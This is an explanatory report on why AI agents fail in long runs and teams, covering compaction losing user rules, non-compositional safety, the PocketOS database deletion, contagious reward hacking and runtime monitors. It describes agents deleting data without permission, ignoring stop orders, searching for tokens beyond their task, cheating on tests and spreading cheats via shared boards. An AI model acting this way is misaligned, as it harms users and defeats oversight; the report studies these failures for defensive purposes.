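A correct instruction can also disappear from an agent's history. Many harnesses, including Codex, condense the history when it grows too long, which developers call *compaction*. Compaction may remove old mistakes, but it may also drop a rule that the user gave at the start.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action without approval. In Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Screenshots show Yue told it to stop three times in about two minutes, but it kept going. Yue had to run to the computer to stop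 it.

Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). The small inbox was a reasonable test of whether the agent understood the instruction, but it could not show whether the instruction would survive compaction, because the run never became long enough to trigger it.

Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In a later post, which appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had previously deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. She had not worked out whether she had missed one. The loss of the original rule also doesn't explain why the agent continued after the new orders to stop.

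Controlled experiments show that compaction can have this effect. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents refused a forbidden action while they could see the rule against it, then performed it after compaction removed the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared three versions of an agent's history: the full text, a summary that kept the user's limits, and a summary that left them out. No model broke the limits in the first two versions, but violations rose substantially in the third, so the cause was the omission of the limits rather than the shortening of the history.

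### Which instructions disappear?

The summaries produced by compaction lose some instructions much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. In real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) also tested rules from real programming sessions, and at most 28.6% survived.

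Summaries probably omit prohibitions partly because they are written to help the agent continue its work, and a prohibition doesn't describe work to be done. An agent may also be able to infer a lost requirement from half-finished code, but nothing in an inbox shows that its owner wants to approve every deletion.

Ordinary benchmark scores can fail to show that compaction has removed users' rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, forcing compaction barely changed the scores of models that can take in about a million tokens. A developer who looked only at task completion could therefore conclude that compaction was harmless.

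A summary can have a section for such rules. OpenClaw's summarising prompt, reproduced in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. But the model writing the summary still has to recognise each rule and copy it accurately. *Lost in Context Compaction* instead proposes extracting the rules and storing them separately from the summary. For a rule as simple as Yue's, the harness could also block every deletion until the user approves it, so the rule would hold even if the model lost the instruction.

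## Why can steps that are each safe produce an unsafe result?

A harness can block deletions because a deletion is a recognisable step that a user may want to forbid, but some harms involve no such step. Suppose a company lets its agent read a confidential sales report to summarise it, and also lets it email customers. If the agent reads the report and then quotes it in an email to a customer, it leaks the report, although the company allowed both actions.

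| Reads the report | Emails a customer | Can leak the report |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

No weighted sum of the two steps can reproduce the last column, because neither step is harmful alone but the two together are. Let *r* be 1 if the agent reads the report and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s* do the same for sending the email. If the risk were *w₁r* + *w₂s*, the second row would require *w₁* = 0 and the third would require *w₂* = 0, so the risk in the last row would also be 0. The product *r* × *s* does fit, but a tester who sees only one step at a time has no evidence that the product matters.

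### A theorem about combined capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of example. Its model consists of capabilities, such as reading a file, and rules for how capabilities combine to provide another. The rule {a, b} → c means that a system with both a and b also has c.

The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is every capability a system starting with A can reach. To find it, start with A, add the results of every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

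The theorem states that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. A single example proves it:

1. Let a be reading the confidential report, b emailing outsiders and c leaking the report. The only rule is {a, b} → c, and c is forbidden.
2. One component has only a. The rule also needs b, so it doesn't apply, and cl({a}) = {a}. This component is safe.
3. Another component has only b. By the same reasoning cl({b}) = {b}, so it is safe too.
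4. Together they have a and b. Now the rule applies, and cl({a, b}) = {a, b, c}, which contains the forbidden capability.

The components could be two tools belonging to one agent, or two agents that work together.

If every rule has only one requirement, two safe components always make a safe system. Any capability the combined system reaches can then be traced back through a single chain of earlier capabilities to one that the system had from the start. That starting capability belongs to one of the two components, which could have followed the whole chain alone. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), where cl, the closure, is the set of all capabilities that can be reached from a starting set. Spera states this only for components whose closures don't overlap, but the argument doesn't need that condition. When a rule has two requirements, the chain splits at that rule, and one branch may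 trace back to A while the other traces back to B.

### How much follows from the theorem

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and accepts that the mathematical observation is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain more access. The theorem shows that a system can be unsafe even when every component passes its check, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

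Spera also examined 900 tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. Such steps can be harmless. In Spera's example of an agent booking a trip to Paris, the agent can book a flight only after it has both found a price and checked the visa requirements. So the 42.6% figure shows that the structure behind the theorem is common in agents' work, but not how often it leads to something forbidden.

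The model also describes what a system could do, which may be far more than it will do. An agent leaks nothing if it emails the customer before reading the report, or if it reads the report first but writes to the customer about something else. In both cases, the closure still includes the leak. To ban every such combination, a company would have to take away either the files or the email, and many useful jobs require both.

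A component's design can change the rules, so Spera's claim that better component design can't repair the failure is too strong. For example, an email tool that refused to send text from confidential files would remove the rule {a, b} → c. But the tool's designer would have to know about the files, and so would already be considering the two components together.

### What checking the whole system would cost

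If someone has written down all the rules, checking the combined system takes little computation. A program counts how many requirements each rule still lacks, lowers the count whenever one becomes available, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. For *n* capabilities and *m* rules with at most *k* requirements each, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of three requirements each, this is about 16,000 elementary steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

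The difficulty is writing down the rules. Nobody has a complete list of what an agent can do by combining a calendar, a web browser and a payment tool, so testers have to try combinations directly, and 100 tools form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Language models make testing harder still because the same two tools may cause a leak in one run and not in the next forty-nine. Spera leaves open how to learn the rules from records of agents' runs and how to handle rules that apply only some of the time.

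### Feature interaction in telephone systems

Telephone engineers ran into a similar problem after computers began to control exchanges in the 1960s, which allowed companies to offer optional features. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality and represents a system built from features as B + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ and so on, where B is the basic service. The plus sign stands for whatever operation combines the features, and that operation need not behave like ordinary addition.

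Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, give the example of a subscriber with both call forwarding and call waiting. Call forwarding sends incoming calls to another number when the line is busy. Call waiting alerts the subscriber to a second caller. Each feature works well alone, but they conflict if a call arrives while the subscriber is on the phone. Separate teams could design and test the two features without finding the conflict.

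Engineers have to find the unwanted interactions rather than forbid them all, because a feature is meant to change how the system behaves. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) reviewed three approaches: better software engineering, formal methods (which analyse a mathematical description of the system), and techniques that work while the system is running. But the position paper *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* says that researchers know too little about which interactions occur in real systems.

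Telephone features follow fixed programs, but an agent chooses which of its tools to combine and in what order. A new request may therefore cause two tools to interact for the first time.

### Changes that are safe only separately

An agent's harness can also gain features one at a time. Some harnesses update themselves by saving new memories, revising the agent's instructions, or adding tools and reusable procedures. A developer might test each change before accepting it.

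*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which members of an authorised group may use any bank account on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Bob can use the new account only after both updates, although nobody decided to give him access.

To look for such failures, the researchers generated updates with existing methods, without an attacker. They took two updates to different parts of the harness and gave an agent based on the model Qwen3-32B the same request under four conditions: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They considered only cases where the agent behaved safely in the first three conditions and could still do its task with each update alone. They counted a case as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates.

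| Test suite | Eligible cases | Unsafe only with both updates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

These 43 failures show that the pattern in Spera's theorem also occurs in working agents. The rates are much less informative, and the researchers say they did not set out to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. Every AgentDojo case included the same new tool and a variant of one request, to calculate a refund, so the 22 failures may reflect peculiarities of that tool. The lowest rate comes from the suite with the widest range of tasks.

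Chance could also produce some of these failures, because a language model's behaviour varies between attempts. If every run had a 1.5% risk of breaking a rule regardless of the updates, about 1.5% of eligible cases would still fail in the fourth condition. To guard against this, the researchers required evidence from the run, such as its tool calls, that the two updates together caused the violation. Repeating all four conditions many times would test this more reliably.

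Some failures occurred only when three updates were combined. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible groups of three (10.9%) were unsafe even though every single update and every pair in the group was safe. On Agent Security Bench, the figure was 3 of 578 (0.5%). Leveson and Thomas list examining interactions in pairs as one of the conditions for studying a system by its parts, but checking every pair would not have revealed the failure in these 18 cases.

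Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as a harness grows. Suppose a harness has *n* memories, *n* instructions and *n* tools. There are 3*n*² + *n*³ ways to combine two or three of these items, using at most one of each kind. That is 1,300 combinations for *n* = 10 and 1,030,000 for *n* = 100. In the larger harness, one more item adds 10,200 combinations.

### Watching for combinations during a run

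Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks combinations only when an agent uses them. The monitor keeps a record of groups of items that have interacted or plausibly might. After each update, it looks at the part of the record closest to the changed item and proposes new groups, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. During a run, the monitor tracks which items are active. Once every item in a group is active in the same decision, it checks the agent's next action and blocks it if unsafe.

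The table compares this monitor with other methods on the 43 failures involving two updates. The times are ranges across the three test suites.

| Method | Failures remaining | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Test selected behaviour after each update | 14 | 17–34 seconds |
| Test the whole harness after each update | 12 | 77–138 seconds |
| Monitor likely combinations | 3 | 20–33 seconds |
| Check every action | 1 | 81–140 seconds |

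The monitor checked only 20% to 34% of actions, but its results were close to those of checking every action. Testing the whole harness after each update missed more failures than the monitor did, even though those tests covered all the updates together. Two updates can have no effect on each other until a later request uses both, and the tests may not include such a request.

The monitor judged actions by the same safety criteria that the researchers used to score the results, an advantage it would lack in ordinary use. The experiment is good evidence that the monitor can tell *when* a combination needs checking. A company would also need a reliable way to recognise harm, and its agents would face situations for which nobody had written criteria.

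### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

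Two people with first-hand knowledge have described what happened. PocketOS's founder is the author of one account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), which appeared the day after the deletion. The other comes from an employee of Railway, the company that hosted the database (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), and appeared after Railway had recovered the data. Each has an interest in blaming someone else, but they agree on most of the events:

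1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a way to do this and found a token, a long password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
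4. The token gave access to everything in the account, including the live system.
5. The agent sent a deletion command directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The command identified the volume only by a code, which belonged to the live database.
6. Railway's API deleted the volume at once. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have taken effect only after 48 hours, and the user could have cancelled it.

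Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make this obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But except for a type of token meant for outside apps, Abdelwahab describes no way to limit what a token can do, so one created to manage the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete that system's data.

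They also differ about the backups. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and that the latest other copy was three months old. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the ordinary backups only looked unavailable after the deletion. Railway recovered all the data, which Crane had feared was permanently lost, but for more than a day PocketOS had no recent copy it could restore by itself.

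When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may be true, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent also listed safety rules from its instructions that it had broken. One prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The rule mentioned only commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, but its purpose clearly covered deleting a database too.

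### Was it an ordinary permissions failure?

Many engineers would blame the powerful token that PocketOS had stored on disk with no expiry date. *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database*, a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that the main faults had little to do with AI. Under the long-established *principle of least privilege*, a program or person should receive only the access their work requires. The commentary compares this to a hotel key, which should open only one room even if it is stolen.

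An earlier accident on Railway supports this view. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a customer deleting the wrong volume with the same API command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer was also trying to fix a fault and lost live data, but the post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The danger therefore existed without AI, and at least one person at Railway knew about it.

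The PocketOS case is a less clear example of safe steps combining to cause harm than the leaked report. The agent overreached when it tried to delete a volume without permission, and a grader who saw the whole run would have objected to that step. A security review could have found fault with the token on its own. But neither problem was enough to cause the loss. The token had done no damage while it lay unused in a file, and the deletion would have failed without a token that reached the live system. In Spera's terms, the loss followed from a rule with several requirements: an obstacle, an agent willing to delete things to get past it, a token within reach, permissions that covered live data, and a delete command that took effect immediately.

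Permissions determine what an agent can do, but they don't explain why the agent searched an unrelated file for a token and used it. The O'Reilly commentary says a narrower token would not be "a total fix", because the agent went looking for a better one, and that the same thing had recently happened to one of the author's clients. Hiding other files from the agent would help more, but it would also make the agent less useful. PocketOS and Railway could have prevented the loss with tighter permissions, but a company that takes this approach still has to find every powerful token its agents can reach.

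Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as first responding that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals for this". Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own AI agent, which submits every destructive change for the user to review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they could not have caught the problem, because Cursor bypassed that agent and used the API directly.

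Crane wants APIs to require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself. The O'Reilly commentary objects that APIs exist for automation, and that customers who want a human to approve each deletion should build that step themselves. Railway chose a delay instead. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that customers now have 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the API. Programs can still delete volumes without waiting for a person, and the protection works regardless of which token an agent finds or why it uses it. A delay helps less against leaks. A harness could hold outgoing emails for an hour, but someone would have to notice the confidential figures in that time, because the company can't take them back once a customer has read them.

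## How do failures spread between agents?

An agent may email another agent instead of a customer. The second agent then works from what the first one wrote, including any mistakes. Many companies now run agents in teams that build on one another's work, so one agent's failure can cause other agents to fail.

### Channels

Suppose an agent preparing sales figures finds that it can pass an automatic check by deleting the rows that fail. The failure can reach other agents in at least four ways:

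- **Messages.** The agent tells a colleague how it passed the check, or puts the trick into a plan that the colleague will carry out.
- **Shared files.** It saves the shortened spreadsheet, and another agent writes a report from it.
- **Shared memory.** It saves a note on how to pass the check, which other agents may read weeks later.
- **Copied examples.** It leaves its script in the team's folder, and an agent with a similar job uses it as a template.

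An agent that reads a spreadsheet with deleted rows inherits only bad data. In other cases, agents may learn to delete rows themselves and pass the habit on. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making failed tests appear as passed. Other models then picked up the cheat from copied code, shared memory and plans written in ordinary language.

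Some channels between agents exist by accident. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that one public program for testing agents put supposedly separate agents on a common network by default. The researchers used this network to pass three random markers from one agent's environment to another's. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Agents in the AISI incident also used material that other agents had left behind.

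An agent that behaves well on its own may still continue another agent's harmful work. When Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 legitimate tasks, the agents did harm in at most one. The researchers then gave them a harmful task that another model had already begun, with the instruction "Continue". Depending on the model, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the agents received the same harmful request directly. The researchers used a model with weakened safeguards to produce the unfinished work, so the experiment measures how agents respond to such work, not how often they would encounter it.

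### The contagion threshold

Let *r* be the average number of other agents that each failing agent causes to fail. One failure leads to *r* more in the first round, *r*² in the second, and so on. After *n* rounds the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

If *r* is below 1, this total never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is above 1, it keeps growing as long as there are new agents to reach.

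| *r* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 1,281 |

Raising *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the final total more than 100 times larger. A weighted sum of the agents' separate failure rates can't predict this, because it leaves out the effect of one failure on the next. The difference is easy to miss in a short test, since after ten rounds the totals are only 7 and 19.

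These are averages for an unlimited population, and the threshold is less sharp in a small team. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents. The claim reached at least seven of them in 4.6% of simulations when *r* was 0.64, and in 19.6% when *r* was 1.20. Even above the threshold, most outbreaks died out early by chance.

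### What determines r?

In the simplest case, *r* is the number of agents that see a failure multiplied by the chance that each one adopts it. An isolated-prompt test can at best estimate the chance of adoption, because the number of agents that see the failure depends on how the agents are connected.

Niu and colleagues showed this by giving one of six copies of grok-4.3 a false answer to pass on. They connected each copy to two, four or five others. In every arrangement, a third of the copies that saw the false answer adopted it, but *r* rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67 as the number of connections increased. Even when every copy could see every other, the spread was limited to a third of them, because the rest had better sources. The prompt stated how reliable each source was, and the model always followed the more reliable one, so the experiment does not show how easily agents mislead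 each other in practice.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that on a forum every agent reads, adding agents is enough to push *r* past the threshold. If each reader has a 10% chance of copying a bad post, *r* (the average number of readers who copy it) is 0.5 with five readers and 5 with fifty. But Niu and colleagues prove that adding connections does not change *r* if each agent divides a fixed amount of influence among its contacts.

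Two groups of agents that are each below the threshold can exceed it when connected. In an example from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), each failing agent in the first group causes 0.75 failures in its own group and 0.40 in the second. Each failing agent in the second group causes 0.45 failures in its own group and 0.55 in the first. Either group would recover alone, but when they are connected, failures grow by about 9% per round.

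Faster correction lowers *r* by giving a failing agent less time to influence others. Honest work can lower it too. Suppose a small share *x* of a team's accepted solutions are cheats, and each agent looks at *k* of them before writing its own. The chance that it sees a cheat is about *kx*. If it then copies the cheat with probability *θ*, and otherwise produces an acceptable honest solution with probability *u*, the share of cheats in the next round is about *kxθ*/*u*. Dividing by *x* gives the result that Hu and colleagues derive:

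r = kθ / u

With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.12, *r* is 0.67 if agents solve 90% of tasks honestly and 1.5 if they solve 40%. Cheating could therefore stay rare on easy tasks and spread on hard ones, even if the agents are equally willing to cheat on both.

Hu and colleagues saw cheating spread through chains of agents in which each agent learned from the one before. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In one set of chains using Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased as agents added more frequent and more persuasive comments to justify it.

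### Vaid's experiments

The most extensive evidence comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six main models, and recorded the design and planned analysis of each experiment in advance. About 80% of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

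Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with several tests. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for instance, it wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the tests. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

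In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone doesn't prove that cheating spread, because the records came from the agents' own teammates, and some problems may have tempted every agent that worked on them.

In other experiments, Vaid therefore controlled the record each agent saw. It contained code from an agent that had cheated in an earlier experiment, and Vaid changed one feature at a time, such as the label or the number of cheats. Agents in each condition worked on the same problems, so differences between problems could not explain the results. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

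| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

One accepted cheat was enough to cause most of the increase. Many gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated without seeing an example, so the effect for that model is smaller than the difference between 94% and 4%, but it is still more than 50 percentage points.

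### What rejecting a cheat achieved

Agents were much less likely to copy a cheat marked "rejected" than the identical code marked "accepted", but most still copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code and assign the labels. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. If four agents read each rejected cheat and copied it at this rate, *r* would be about 1.4, so even a reviewer that catches nearly every cheat might not stop the spread.

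An accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method, because the record contains code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

Cheating carried over to new tasks mainly within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

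### Spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Nothing was labelled "accepted". In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid placed the first cheater but did not assign the later ones, so some of this difference may have other causes. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty. An agent that sees honest attempts fail might therefore start to cheat without copying anyone.

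The spread also depended heavily on the task. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But not all of Anthropic's models are resistant. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52% of its solutions after seeing three examples and in 85% after seeing ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%.

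GPT-5.5 looked less resistant when it could try again. On tasks where its first solution failed, it went on to cheat 15% of the time after seeing three examples and 25% of the time after seeing ten. A test that scored only the first answer would have missed this cheating.

### Do agents correct one another?

Agents can also spread warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one unlabelled cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, and to 2 when two teammates did. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

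The warning was less effective if it came after the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid arranged for the honest agents to post these warnings, so the results show how agents respond to a warning, not how often they would give one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews the real incidents of 2026 and finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour.

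Reviewers can also help. When Hu and colleagues had separate agents check code before delivery, those agents blocked most cheats. But most reviewers were more likely to approve a cheat when told that the code had passed its tests, and the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

A general warning may be enough to prevent some kinds of spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed messages that urged agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. Harmful ideas usually spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in each agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

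### Agents of Chaos

In these experiments, researchers planted most of the failures they studied. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead gave six agents persistent memory, email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own computers. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them fail, and described the results in eleven main case studies.

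In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux, about their recent projects. The request was harmless, though the researcher hoped to start an endless conversation. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the exchange.

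The researcher then asked both agents to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents kept replying for about an hour, according to the revised version of the study (the first version said at least nine days). Without being asked, they designed a protocol for working together, and Flux set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely. Each reply followed the instructions, but neither agent had been told when to stop.

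The agents sometimes corrected each other without being asked. In one case, a researcher separately asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira promised to refuse them in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have outlasted the conversation.

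Agreement between agents can also give false reassurance. Someone emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's chat account. Both agents asked that account for confirmation, accepted its answer and praised each other's caution. They were right to reject the email, but an impostor controlling the account would have given the same answer. Because both agents relied on the same account, the second check added almost nothing to the first.

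Case studies like these can't show how often a failure happens, and Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. They gave the agents unusually broad access, against the software's security advice. They also did not repeat the conversations with one agent removed, so the cases can't show how much the interaction between agents contributed to each failure.

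## Why do tests made of isolated prompts miss these failures?

The hour-long exchange between Ash and Flux grew out of many replies, none of them wrong by itself, so a test with one input and one output could not have produced it. Some of the reasons such tests miss these failures are mathematical and apply to any system that acts in many steps. Others concern what the tester scores and whether a model's words are good evidence of an agent's actions.

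### Too many paths

An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ different trajectories. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years to finish.

If the safety of each action didn't depend on the others and the risks simply added up, 200 tests would be enough, one for each action at each step. If actions interact, the tester needs 19,000 tests to cover every pair of actions at different steps, and 1.14 million to cover every group of three.

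A tester can measure how often an agent fails without testing every possible trajectory. A random sample of 1,000 runs would estimate a failure rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, however many trajectories exist, just as a poll of 1,000 people works in a large country. But the sample has to consist of whole runs, in the same proportions as in real use. A suite of separate prompts doesn't sample runs this way, so the coverage assumption fails.

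### States that a test never reaches

An agent may make a dangerous choice only after several correct steps. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) audited 86 runs in which agents seemed to have broken a stated policy, and confirmed that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut to finish its task. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, for example by requesting an extension or joining a queue. In 69, it had already opened the policy or another document that stated the limit. A test that stopped after the agent's first attempt would have recorded good behaviour in most of these cases.

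A tester can write a state from late in a run into a prompt, for instance by describing the agent's failed attempts, but only if the tester already knows about that state. The description also replaces the history that the agent would have built up itself, which may affect its judgment. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence from Anthropic's incident better than the original agent had, so the assumption of independence fails as well as the assumption of coverage. Other states arise only in a long run, such as the compaction that Summer Yue blamed for the loss of the rule about deleting emails.

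More skilled agents reach more of these states, so an older model's lack of failures is weak evidence about its successor, even if both would make the same choices in the same state.

### Rare combinations

Suppose an agent publishes a confidential file only if three conditions hold in the same run: the mail server rejects the attachment, compaction has just removed the rule about customer data, and the file contains customers' names. If each condition holds independently in 1 run in 100, all three hold together in 1 run in a million.

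If a failure occurs in one run per million, a tester who samples 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01. If people delegate 10 million such tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

A simple formula gives the most that a clean result can prove. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

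p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
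| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the exact formula is better for them. Jones and colleagues filtered for tasks with five clean runs, then found harm on reworded versions of the same tasks. By the exact formula, five clean runs leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from real use. Ten thousand prompts that rework the same hundred situations provide much less evidence than ten thousand different ones. When the tests are isolated prompts, no server rejects anything and no history grows long enough to condense, so the example failure would never appear, however many tests the tester ran. The bound would be correct for the prompts in the suite but would not apply to the agent.

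Multiplying the three rates is risky too, because the conditions may not be independent. Long, difficult runs are more likely to include both a blocked route and a condensed history. In the extreme case, the same 1% of runs would meet all three conditions, and the failure would occur once in 100 runs instead of once in a million.

### The route behind a correct answer

An isolated-prompt test scores a single output, which is everything the model did. An agent's final answer is only the last of many steps, so scoring that answer alone leaves out the earlier ones. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step, a tester can check the steps one at a time, but still has to check all of them.

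Many tests of agents check only the end of the run. For example, τ²-bench compares the final state of a database and the agent's final message with the correct ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule, such as a requirement to ask for confirmation, check the result of an action or use a particular tool.

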